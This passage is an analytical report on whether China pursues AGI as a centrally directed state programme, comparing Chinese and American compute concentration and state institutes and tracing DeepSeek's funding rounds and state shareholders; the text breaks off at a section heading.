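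Companies have also got round the controls themselves by stockpiling chips, smuggling them and building data centres abroad, from Mexico to Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Chinese planners would find it harder to pool chips in Malaysia, because they are outside the national network.

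Washington has agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is about a generation behind the company's best chips. The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров, чтобы вытеснить Nvidia* reports that the US Commerce Department approved sales to about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but that none had received any chips by June 2026. If China imported three million H200s in 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations estimates, it would gain an amount of computing power that its own chipmakers could not match before 2028 or 2029, and some of its data centres could rank among the largest in the world.

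A leadership racing toward AGI would want those chips quickly and concentrate them in very few places. If the companies receive them and use them for their own products, a lack of intent to race becomes the better explanation. Bloomberg interprets the lack of deliveries as a sign that Beijing is growing more confident about replacing foreign chips with Chinese ones. If so, the government is putting self-reliance ahead of speed. But the delay could have other causes, such as the terms of the American licences.

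If one laboratory had exclusive use of China's first ultra-large cluster for a year or more, that would also suggest a state programme, whereas ordinary leasing to many customers would not. An order moving chips from one company to another would be even stronger evidence. For now, the chip shortage explains why China has no known site to match the largest American ones, but the scattering of the chips it does have is better explained by the state's lack of intent to concentrate them.

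### Making Chinese chips the cheap choice

The state clearly wants companies to use Chinese chips. The finance ministry has proposed treating Chinese products as 20 per cent cheaper when public bodies compare bids. A Chinese server priced at 110,000 yuan would then count as 88,000, less than a foreign one at 100,000. Energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese processors. In May 2026 nine types of Chinese AI chip passed a government security review, which should help their makers sell to customers with stricter security requirements.

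Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, argues in the DigiChina collection that such measures make following the state's aims the cheapest option on the market, so officials do not have to order anyone to adopt a particular chip. Alibaba has shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips that it designed itself, and has built clusters of Chinese chips that serve more than 400 clients. Zhipu adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, before the Five-Year Plan was final.

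This is mostly steering. But Sun also writes that compatibility with Chinese hardware has become a de facto requirement for large public contracts, and a developer that depends on such contracts has little choice. The 80 per cent rule in the reported network plan would be outright direction, but only of the data centres in that network. Export controls probably also explain part of the shift to Chinese chips. None of these measures determines what a developer builds with the chips. Sun worries less about whether companies will align than about what happens if the state has backed the wrong technology.

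### American concentration without state direction

In 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer belonged to the US government. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had about 28,000 chips and cost about $200 million. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's first Colossus, with 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion.

Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing rose from about 40 per cent to about 80 per cent over the same period. These figures probably understate the change, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. The United States had about three-quarters of the capacity, so the figures largely reflect American companies. They are less useful for China, because Pilz and colleagues count any system owned by a company as private, which puts state-owned China Mobile in the same category as Alibaba.

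American companies also have the largest sites in more recent data. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site of Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic first in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts, or about six times the power of Horinger. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, has 824. The five largest sites that Epoch expects by 2028 are also corporate projects, and the largest of them is a Microsoft site in Wisconsin with 2,263 megawatts.

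By Epoch AI's estimates, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and sites linked to Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each held it. American chips are thus concentrated among several rival companies. Some rivals also rent capacity to one another. For example, Epoch lists Anthropic as the user of xAI's first Colossus data center.

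Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $224 billion on capital investment in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). Estimates for the largest American companies in 2026 range from $600 billion to $760 billion, depending on when analysts made them and which companies they included. At Bloomberg's figure of $725 billion, these companies would spend in about five months what the reported Chinese plan would spend in five years. The real gap is smaller, though still very large, because data centres are cheaper to build in China and the Chinese sum leaves out private companies.

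Epoch AI puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 per cent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, three and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak share. No official chose the sites for this investment or set the companies a common goal.

Investors can slow this spending, a constraint that a state programme might avoid. Epoch expected capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would need to use savings or outside finance. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion that autumn but cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors worried about the cost of AI infrastructure, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

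### Washington's growing part

The federal government provides much less direct funding. Its budget for research on AI and information technology was $11.2 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025). That is less than 3 per cent of what the four companies invested in 2025.

Stargate is a private venture run by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. President Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025, when OpenAI and its partners said they would spend up to $500 billion over four years. The government's role was to endorse the project and promise help with electricity and permits. By May 2026, Stargate had about seven gigawatts of planned capacity and an estimated investment of more than $400 billion.

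Companies are supplying much of the money for the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme for using AI in scientific research. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD are putting in more than $1 billion between them, while observers expected the government to add $100 million, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026). The plan includes a regional computing network to link more than 14 institutions in ten south-eastern states. A platform called National Compute will pool capacity from laboratories and cloud companies, rent it to researchers by the job and give out $100 million in computing credits. The platform's target is two gigawatts by 2030.

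Genesis is therefore more like the Chinese network and its vouchers than the Manhattan Project. An article in *Study Times*, the journal of the Party's main training school, cited "Project Genesis" and American chip subsidies as precedents for the "extraordinary measures" in the new Five-Year Plan, according to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*.

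The US government has also become an investor. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, it has announced 43 deals for shares or rights to buy them since the start of Trump's second term, worth around $30 billion. Of these, 14 were in chips. In the largest chip deal, in August 2025, the government took a 9.9 per cent stake in Intel for $8.9 billion, without a seat on the board.

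In June 2026 the news site NOTUS reported that senior officials had also discussed taking stakes in AI developers. According to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026), the companies would hand over shares voluntarily, and the government would use the returns for public purposes, perhaps including a dividend for households. The idea came at least partly from the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised it with Trump in 2025, and in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund. Critics objected that the government would be both shareholder and regulator.

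In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI was discussing giving the US government 5 per cent of the company. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion, more than seven times the capital of China's National AI Industry Investment Fund. But donated shares would bring OpenAI no new money, and without votes or a board seat they would give officials little say over what it built.

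The talks have not led to a publicly announced deal. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no such discussions. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that when *Time* magazine later asked Trump about investing in the two companies, he replied "I might". The named participants in OpenAI's November funding round were private firms and a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates.

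Regulation may give Washington more influence than owning shares would. In the same week as the NOTUS report, Trump signed an executive order for government oversight of AI models before release, and OpenAI said it would comply, according to Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*. Like China's filing rules, the order lets officials examine a model but leaves the company to decide what to train.

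| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Technology companies, state telecoms firms and local governments, with far more central borrowing if the reported plan goes ahead | Mostly companies, their investors and their lenders |
| Who decides | Companies choose their models, while officials have a growing say over sites and chip suppliers | Company executives, within limits set by investors and power supplies |
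| Largest site | Not firmly established; Huawei's Horinger site has about 170 megawatts | New Carlisle, about 1,037 megawatts |
| The state's levers | Siting rules, bonds, procurement preferences, power subsidies, vouchers and security reviews | Export controls, oversight before release, permits, research funds and possibly shares |

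## State AI institutes and what their publications show

Private companies have built China's strongest models, but the state also sponsors research institutes that openly pursue AGI. These institutes are the best evidence that the state itself wants AGI. In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Matthew Johnson argues that Beijing has combined frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy into "a single, state-directed project of geoeconomic power." William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open Chinese sources, and his colleagues at CSET have collected much of the evidence on the institutes, including counts of their scientific papers.

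### The institutes and their sponsors

The clearest case is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which Beijing's Party committee and government helped set up in 2020, with backing from the science and education ministries and with Peking and Tsinghua universities as partners. Its founding director, Zhu Songchun (also written Song-Chun Zhu), is a computer-vision specialist who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. According to CSET, he has recruited about 30 top scientists educated at leading American and British universities. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes BIGAI as the only Chinese AI laboratory that openly has AGI as its sole mission. CSET's *China’s Cognitive AI Research* reports that in October 2022 BIGAI became the host of the country's only national key laboratory for general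 AI.

Zhu told senior state bodies that his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite". He had an obvious interest in persuading them, and his project, with 30 scientists, was far smaller than the atomic bomb effort, which involved 26 ministries and commissions.

Huang Tiejun of Peking University founded an older institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), in 2018. Its goal was to build "strong AI" (human-level AI), according to Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*. BAAI is a non-profit laboratory with government backing, and its annual conference brings together officials and industry. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* reports that a deputy science minister and a deputy mayor of Beijing spoke there in 2023. A photograph in The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI*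 (2025) shows the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot AI and two other start-ups discussing the road to AGI at the 2024 conference. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, is also a leading figure at BAAI. The academy may therefore matter more for the people it connects than for its models.

The state institutes do more than pursue AGI. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists two government-backed institutes, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the most promising Chinese counterparts to other countries' AI safety institutes.

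The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research organisation, has a broader programme. Its Institute of Automation in Beijing works on both language models and brain-inspired systems, and its Institute of Software opened a centre for AGI software in 2024. The academy has also extended its work to Wuhan, an industrial city on the Yangtze. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two connected efforts there.

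In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced a general AI platform to bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. They followed it in December with an institute, Wuhan AI Research, which planned a staff of 200. Peking University opened another institute in the same zone in November 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator". This is a virtual city in which software agents stand in for residents, so that officials can test how the agents respond to a decision. Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024 and said it could help manage very large cities, for example by monitoring the movement of people.

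Hannas and colleagues see Wuhan as a test bed for a national system that would become more intelligent as it learned from the people it managed. The city simulator has concrete uses in planning and surveillance, and a city government could want it for those even if it had no interest in AGI. Its developers still only hope that it will lead to AGI.

Computing capacity gives a rough idea of these institutes' scale, since CSET's three studies from 2025 don't give their budgets. The Wuhan AI Computing Center, which hosts the Institute of Automation's main model, Zidong Taichu, had 400 petaflops in September 2024. If its operators counted at 16-bit precision, that equals about 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 0.5% of Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for Huawei's Horinger site. The centre was also serving about 300 companies. The institutes may use chips elsewhere, and Wuhan expected to have 30 exaflops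 citywide in 2025, or about 30,000 H100s. But the centre central to the Wuhan programme was far too small for a crash effort to build frontier models.

### Alternatives to larger language models

Many of the institutes' leaders doubt that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can reach AGI by themselves. Developers train these models on trillions of words and word fragments, with the basic task of predicting the next one. Critics call this "big data, small task". Zhu wants "small data, big task", meaning a system that learns from a few examples, as a child does, and can handle tasks it wasn't prepared for. He compares the achievements of Chinese language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the Moon.

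Zhu would also give the system values, meaning built-in preferences that lead it to set its own tasks. A system that preferred order, for example, might tidy a room without being told to. BIGAI is trying out these ideas on Tong Tong, a virtual child that learns by exploring a simulated environment. Its researchers have also designed the Tong Test, which scores a system's values as well as its vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning.

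Embodied AI gives software a physical or simulated body and lets it learn from the results of its actions. A robot that drops a glass, for example, gets direct evidence that glasses break, which a language model can learn from text. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) shows that many leading Chinese scientists consider this kind of experience important for AGI. Such experience is slow to gather. A centre in Shanghai aimed to collect 10 million records of physical actions by the end of 2025, whereas the developers of language models could start with text already on the internet.

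Brain-inspired networks imitate biology more closely than ordinary neural networks, in which each artificial neuron passes on a number whenever the network runs. In a spiking network, a neuron adds up its inputs and sends a pulse only when the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 1 and inputs of 0.4 each, it would fire on the third input and then start again. Neurons need little energy when they aren't firing, and the timing of the pulses can carry information. Zeng Yi, of the Institute of Automation, is building a general AI platform on spiking networks. The institute's director, Xu Bo, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming have also suggested using learning rules closer to the brain's to improve or replace the usual training method, which traces each error back through the whole network.

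Hannas and colleagues see a political reason for the state to support such work. Nobody can fully control what a language model will say, while Zhu offers the prospect of a system with approved values built in, which may well appeal to officials. But the regulator has accepted more than a thousand generative AI services for public use, so it evidently considers language models controllable enough for now.

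Some of the technical criticism is also out of date. In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues cited the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles on which people averaged 80 per cent and the best AI systems about 30 per cent. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the original version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. The puzzles are no longer much reason to expect another approach to overtake language models, though language models may still fall short of AGI.

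### What the CSET studies counted

For *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, CSET's analysts searched a large collection of scholarly databases for papers on both AGI and language models, published in 2021 or later, with mainly Chinese authors. They found about 35 papers this way and another 43 through web searches. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. A subject expert reviewed the remaining 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of research on problems that keep language models from becoming general. From these papers, scientists' statements and government documents, Hannas and colleagues conclude that China "follows a state-driven, diverse AI development plan."

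The 24 papers show that Chinese scientists are doing such research, but not how much of China's research it represents. To measure that share, CSET would need a total for comparison, such as the number of all Chinese papers on language models. The study also includes no count of American papers found with the same keywords, so it cannot show that Chinese research is more varied than American research.

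One of the highlighted papers describes a brain-inspired method that helps a network keep old skills when it learns new ones. Others are ordinary work on language models, including a more efficient way to adapt them and a survey of their tendency to make things up. Zhu is an author of at least six of the 24, so his programme has a large influence on the sample. Another paper is by Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot. Both men's companies are investing in larger language models, which suggests that a scientist's publications on a technology's weaknesses are a poor guide to whether he will invest in it.

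*China's Embodied AI* searched titles and abstracts from January 2022 to September 2025 for five English and Chinese versions of the term. Tsinghua University came first with 43 papers, followed by Peking University with 26. The 12 leading institutions had a total of 199, or about 53 a year, but the number of distinct papers is lower if any of them wrote papers together. The search would miss relevant studies that don't use the term, such as one on robot hands, and include papers whose authors added it only because it was fashionable.

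Fashion may explain some of the growth in publications on embodied AI. Publications jumped in the second quarter of 2025, just after Premier Li Qiang first included embodied intelligence in the government's annual work report. Few laboratories could have planned, completed and published new research in that time, but some may have relabelled work already under way. Hannas and colleagues link a brief rise in early 2023 to the appearance of embodied AI centres in Beijing and Shanghai, but their timeline dates the Beijing centre to November 2023, after the rise. They acknowledge that the research may lead only to better robots.

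*China's Cognitive AI Research*, CSET's largest count, covers 850 papers from 2018 to 2022. The analysts searched a dozen topics that they considered steps toward AGI, such as memory, reasoning and embodiment, and then selected papers by hand. They excluded thousands on self-driving cars, surveillance and other routine applications, and CSET cautions that the collection does not represent Chinese AI research in general. The collection shows that work on AGI-related topics was widespread, with more than 2,000 authors, but the number of excluded papers suggests that applications received more attention.

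In the same study, CSET attributes 70 per cent of the papers to five institutions in Beijing, including BIGAI and the Institute of Automation. CSET added up each institution's papers, so that share is too high if the institutions wrote papers together. One paper by a professor at both Peking University and BIGAI, for example, would count as two entries. CSET also reports that 370 Chinese institutions averaged 3.9 papers each, which implies about 1,440 entries in all. The five institutions had 587 of these, or 41 per cent. Beijing is still clearly the centre of this research, but being in the same city does not make its universities and institutes a single programme.

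None of these counts measures money or computing power. A team that spends a year training one large model may publish a single report. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot published the reports on their own models, R1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 ranked China first in the number of AI papers published in 2023. For 2024, it counted 15 notable models from China and 40 from the United States, and companies built nearly 90 per cent of the notable models worldwide.

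CSET analysts Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) wrote in *China's Advanced AI Research* that methods based on big data and heavy computing were receiving most of the resources and attention in China, as elsewhere. Their first two examples were the research arms of Baidu and Alibaba.

### Many approaches, and who chooses between them

Hannas and colleagues describe two main state-funded blocs in China's AGI research, one around the Institute of Automation and the other around Peking University, Tsinghua and BIGAI. Each favours its own approach, and both have continued. A central programme can also pursue different approaches at once. The Manhattan Project pursued two fuels, for example, but one organisation could compare their progress and move money between them. No public evidence points to a body with that power over China's AGI research.

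The state directs some of this work. It helped create BIGAI for a stated purpose and chose Zhu to run it, though the technical approach is his own. Researchers compete for other public money. The National Natural Science Foundation's 2025 guide, for example, sets out research topics on embodied agents and human-like learning, and researchers propose the projects. Such grants keep alternative approaches going.

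The diversity that CSET emphasises is therefore evidence against concentration, but it does not establish who is in charge. If the state divided its AGI money equally among language models, robots and brain-inspired networks, with one project each, the concentration index would be 0.33. If many laboratories worked on each approach, the index would be much lower.

Hannas and colleagues argue that this patience could succeed, as it did with solar panels. Early state support helped China reach at least 75 per cent of world production. But solar panels already worked when the government backed them, and producers mainly had to make them better and cheaper. Nobody yet knows whether a spiking network or a robot can become generally intelligent. A state that supports several approaches may be sensibly hedging against the failure of language models rather than rushing to reach AGI first.

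### City and provincial AGI programmes

Local governments have put general AI into the names of their programmes. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* reports that the State Council's 2017 plan and later documents had rarely mentioned general systems, but that official interest rose in 2023, along with concern about a lack of computing power. Because the Chinese term for general AI is ambiguous, the programmes' contents are a better guide to their aims than their names are.

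| Place | Programme | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Measures on general AI, May 2023 | Shared computing power, open training data, research on large models, testing, and work on robots and brain-like systems |
| Anhui | General AI action plan, 2023–2025 | Related to a competition with more than 300 teams; some winners could get multimillion-dollar subsidies if they set up in the province |
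| Inner Mongolia | General AI competition, December 2023 | Applications from more than 120 companies, and a centre to connect AI with industry |
| Shanghai | General AI tasks, April 2025 | Computing power, data and models for robots, and work on scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired AI |

Beijing, the city with the most AGI researchers, has the measures most relevant to AGI. Four of the five items in their research section concern language models, the same technology OpenAI was developing, and the fifth concerns "new paths" such as embodied and brain-inspired systems. The measures also cover uses of AI in medicine, finance, government and self-driving cars.

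Anhui's subsidies pay companies to move, much like the rewards other places give for registering a chatbot. The Jamestown Foundation treats the local programmes as test beds for a national AGI goal. They may also serve that purpose, but the prospect of jobs and tax revenue is reason enough for a province to hold a competition, and the "general AI" label is useful when the leadership is praising the technology.

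The newer robot programmes have industrial targets. In February 2025 Beijing announced a plan to develop more than 100 key technologies, deploy about 10,000 robots and build an industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Ningbo, Shenzhen, Hefei, Wuhan and Chengdu have opened their own robot centres. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, lists growth, economic power and military power among the benefits Chinese policymakers expect from embodied AI, and mentions AGI only as a possibility. China's growing labour shortage also gives factories a reason to buy robots, whether or not they ever become generally intelligent.

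Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025), in *Embodied AI*, argue that Beijing expects true dominance in AI to come from machines that can act on their own in the physical world. On this view, robots are a goal in themselves, and Chinese leaders could consider themselves successful without building AGI.

### What missing papers can reveal

Scientists can also reveal a programme when they stop publishing. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission. He found none, and the leading American fission physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He inferred that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. He was right about the secrecy, which American physicists had begun to organise in 1940. But Stalin did not have to rely on Flyorov's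 inference, because Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research.

Flyorov's inference worked because he knew who would normally have been publishing, and many of them had stopped at the same time. A similar sign in China would be a sudden halt in papers by scientists such as Zhu, Zeng and Tang, especially if large numbers of chips disappeared from the market at the same time. BIGAI has instead publicised Tong Tong on the website of the American journal *Science*, and Peking University's Wuhan institute presented its simulator at a forum. Such publicity would be unusual for a group trying to avoid foreign attention, though an institute may publicise one project and hide another.

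China's private developers have also been open. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish reports on their methods and release their models' weights (trained parameters), so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. In July 2026, the planning agency drew attention to such releases, whereas a government trying to keep a decisive technology to itself would be more likely to forbid them.

American developers have published less about their best models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and the details of its training. An observer in China might have suspected a secret government programme, but OpenAI also had competitors, and commercial secrecy was enough to explain the decision. A Chinese company that stops releasing weights may likewise just want customers to pay.

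The open releases of July 2026 show that China's leading private developers had not generally become secretive before then, though a single company could have published an older model while keeping a better one for itself. CSET's count of embodied AI papers ends in September 2025, so it cannot show whether the state institutes published less in 2026.

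## DeepSeek: a private laboratory that took state money

DeepSeek's openness about its methods is hard to reconcile with a secret programme, but in other ways the company looks like a state champion. Its founder wants to build AGI, its models are among the best in China, and in June 2026 it sold a small stake to a state fund. Some American politicians had treated it as an arm of the Chinese state well before that sale.

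### From a hedge fund to R1

Liang Wenfeng, born in 1985, began trading with two university classmates during the global financial crisis. They later founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses computer models to choose its trades, and the fund bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the American export controls began. In 2023 Liang founded DeepSeek as an offshoot of High-Flyer's AI research unit, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026).

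世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％* reports that Liang said from the start he would take no outside money. High-Flyer paid most of DeepSeek's costs, so no venture investors were pressing him for a product, and he was free of the buyback clauses that bind most Chinese founders. In early interviews he said that his goal was AGI and that the American ban on advanced chips worried him more than money did. In April 2026 he still held about 84 per cent of the economic interest in DeepSeek and all of the votes.

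DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek trained it largely by rewarding correct final answers. R1 came close to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download its weights. A week after the release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether developers would need so many chips.

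There is no public sign that a ministry ordered R1, paid for it or set its deadline. The state helped in a general way, because most of DeepSeek's researchers had studied at Chinese public universities, but that support is open to every company in the field.

### The meetings with Li Qiang and Xi Jinping

On the day of R1's release, Liang took part in a meeting where Premier Li Qiang collected opinions on the government's draft annual report. On 17 February 2025, Xi Jinping received him and other entrepreneurs in Beijing. Several of them spoke, including the heads of Huawei and the robot maker Unitree, but Liang did not.

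Officials everywhere learned from the invitations that DeepSeek had the leadership's approval. Over the next few weeks, city governments, hospitals and state-owned companies hurried to install its models. Some would have done so anyway, since R1 was famous by then and free to download, and the timing doesn't show how many were responding to the leadership's approval.

Neither meeting led to any announced grant, state contract or public investment. Xi held his meeting to reassure private business in general after the crackdown on technology companies. The state fund bought its shares 16 months later, when DeepSeek was seeking money for its own reasons.

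### Levers short of ownership

Officials had ways of influencing DeepSeek long before the state owned any of it. Some of these are on the public record, and others have only been reported in the press, without confirmation from the company or the government.

In March 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer was holding some researchers' passports. This has not been confirmed. If true, the restrictions are a severe form of control over these employees and make it harder for foreign companies to hire them, but they do not directly affect what the employees build.

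The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. After repeated technical problems, the company reportedly returned to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. A company under state direction would not have had that choice, but trying to comply apparently delayed DeepSeek by months.

DeepSeek's later cooperation with Huawei is well documented. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* notes that V4, the large model DeepSeek released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips. Huawei also had access to V4 before its release, while the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD did not, according to 陳 in *DeepSeek註冊資本大增50%！梁文鋒持股從1%變34%*. But DeepSeek had a commercial reason to cooperate, because it expected to cut its prices once Huawei shipped its next chip, the Ascend 950.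 Export controls gave it another reason to cooperate, so V4 alone is weak evidence of state pressure.

Companies must file public models with the Cyberspace Administration, and DeepSeek's models are on the register. Officials can use this requirement to delay or block a launch in China. DeepSeek will soon need other permits too. On 24 November 2026 it added telecommunications services to its registered business, and IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务* explains that a company must hold a licence to offer them.

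Fortune reported in May 2026 that China's economic authorities had begun in April to require strategic AI companies to get approval before accepting American investment. The government has published little about the rule. DeepSeek began looking for investors that April, and nearly all the known ones are Chinese companies and funds. The rule may have limited Liang's choice, but Washington had restricted the same investments since January 2025, so he might have found few American backers anyway.

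### The first outside investors

Early reports in April 2026 said DeepSeek was seeking at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. By June it had raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of more than $50 billion.

Anthropic's preview of its Mythos model seems to have changed Liang's mind about outside money. *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026) relays a report that he was alarmed by the model, which can find and exploit software flaws, and concluded that matching it would take far more data and computing power. DeepSeek had also lost some of its core researchers, and shares with a market price can help a company keep its staff.

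Liang led the round himself. He contributed about 20 billion yuan, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Tencent invested about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The other investors included the internet companies NetEase and JD.com.

Nearly all the outside investors put their money into a limited partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, which then bought 8.52 per cent of DeepSeek. Its general partner, a company 99 per cent owned by Liang, makes the partnership's decisions. The investors share in any profit but have no vote, and they cannot sell for five years.

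Liang told investors he would keep pursuing AGI and releasing open models. According to Jiang's source, he said DeepSeek was interested only in work that would make its models more intelligent. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports, however, that some investors have pushed for new ways to charge users, and that DeepSeek is enlarging its teams for AI agents, software that carries out complex work by itself.

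### Which state fund invested, and how much

证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) reports that the company registry lists the National AI Industry Investment Fund as a shareholder with 0.28 per cent. Before the round closed, several reports had mistakenly named the chip Big Fund as an investor or even as the round's leader. The mistake is understandable, because part of the AI fund's capital came from the Big Fund.

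The price comes from an unlikely source, the luggage maker Anhui Korrun, which had put money into one of the funds behind the deal. Korrun told the stock exchange that this fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 per cent of DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). From these figures we can work out the state fund's part:

- **Value of the company:** 2.9 billion ÷ 0.008265 = about 351 billion yuan.
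- **Cost of the state's stake:** 0.28 per cent of 351 billion = about 980 million yuan.
- **Share of the round:** 0.98 billion ÷ 51 billion = about 1.9 per cent.

The result agrees with the 980 million yuan reported in the Chinese press and the roughly $150 million given by Mint's sources. Other estimates of DeepSeek's value at the time range from 320 billion to 400 billion yuan, which would put the cost of the stake between 0.9 billion and 1.1 billion yuan. The stake of 0.28 per cent comes from the registered shares, so it doesn't depend on these valuations. The AI fund committed less than 2 per cent of its 60 billion yuan in capital.

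The AI fund got better terms than anyone else. It bought its shares directly, and The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* reports that it has voting rights and can sell its shares at any time. The registry confirms the direct purchase, but the claims about voting rights and freedom to sell come from unnamed sources. If votes are proportional to shares, the fund had 0.28 per cent of the votes after the round and Liang controlled essentially all the rest.

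According to Mint, the fund at one point planned to lead the round, but it ended up with a much smaller part. Nobody has explained why. Liang may have refused, or officials may have decided that a token stake was enough. But if the state had been set on taking charge of DeepSeek, this round was the obvious opportunity, and Liang kept control of the company.

### The second round

DeepSeek went back to investors for money within weeks. It sought 50 billion yuan in July and eventually raised about 105.5 billion. The new shareholders appeared in the registry in November. In *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, 刘 (2026) describes the round as the largest venture investment ever made in a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek has not confirmed the sums.

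| | First round (June 2026) | Second round (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Valuation afterwards | About 350 billion yuan | About 615 billion yuan |
| Tencent | About 10 billion yuan | About 10 billion yuan |
| CATL | About 5 billion yuan | About 10 billion yuan |
| State investors' share of the money | About 2 per cent | About 27 per cent |
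| Liang's stake afterwards | 81.65 per cent | 67.4 per cent |

The rise in state money is the most important change. The 27 per cent figure comes from a report by The Information, relayed in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each investor's registered share of the new partnership, which allows a rough check. China Mobile and the state-backed broker CITIC Securities hold 7.65 per cent each, a fund linked to the insurer China Life holds 4.78 per cent, China Telecom holds 2.87 per cent, and two vehicles of the investment bank CICC hold 1.91 per cent between them. These shares add up to 24.9 per cent, or 26.5 per cent with an investment firm linked to the chipmaker SMIC, so the reported figure is about right.

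The 2 per cent figure for the first round is probably too low. It is almost exactly the AI fund's share alone, but several state-owned banks also hold small indirect stakes through the National Green Development Fund.

State investors therefore put about 28 billion yuan into the second round, about 29 times what the AI fund had paid in June. The new partnership owns 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek, and the state investors' share of it amounts to about 4.6 per cent of the company. Their investment gave them no vote, because Liang's company is again the general partner (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*).

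The second round also diluted the AI fund's stake, which fell to about 0.23 per cent if the fund bought no new shares. New shares equal to 0.16 per cent of DeepSeek did not go to the new partnership. Even if the AI fund bought all of these, it would hold less than 0.4 per cent.

DeepSeek evidently had more bargaining power than its prospective investors. 杨 reports that the company vetted them and turned at least one away, gave them little information, and told those who asked for better terms that there was nothing to discuss. One state investor stayed out because its policy barred it from joining such a partnership.

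### What a small stake can bring

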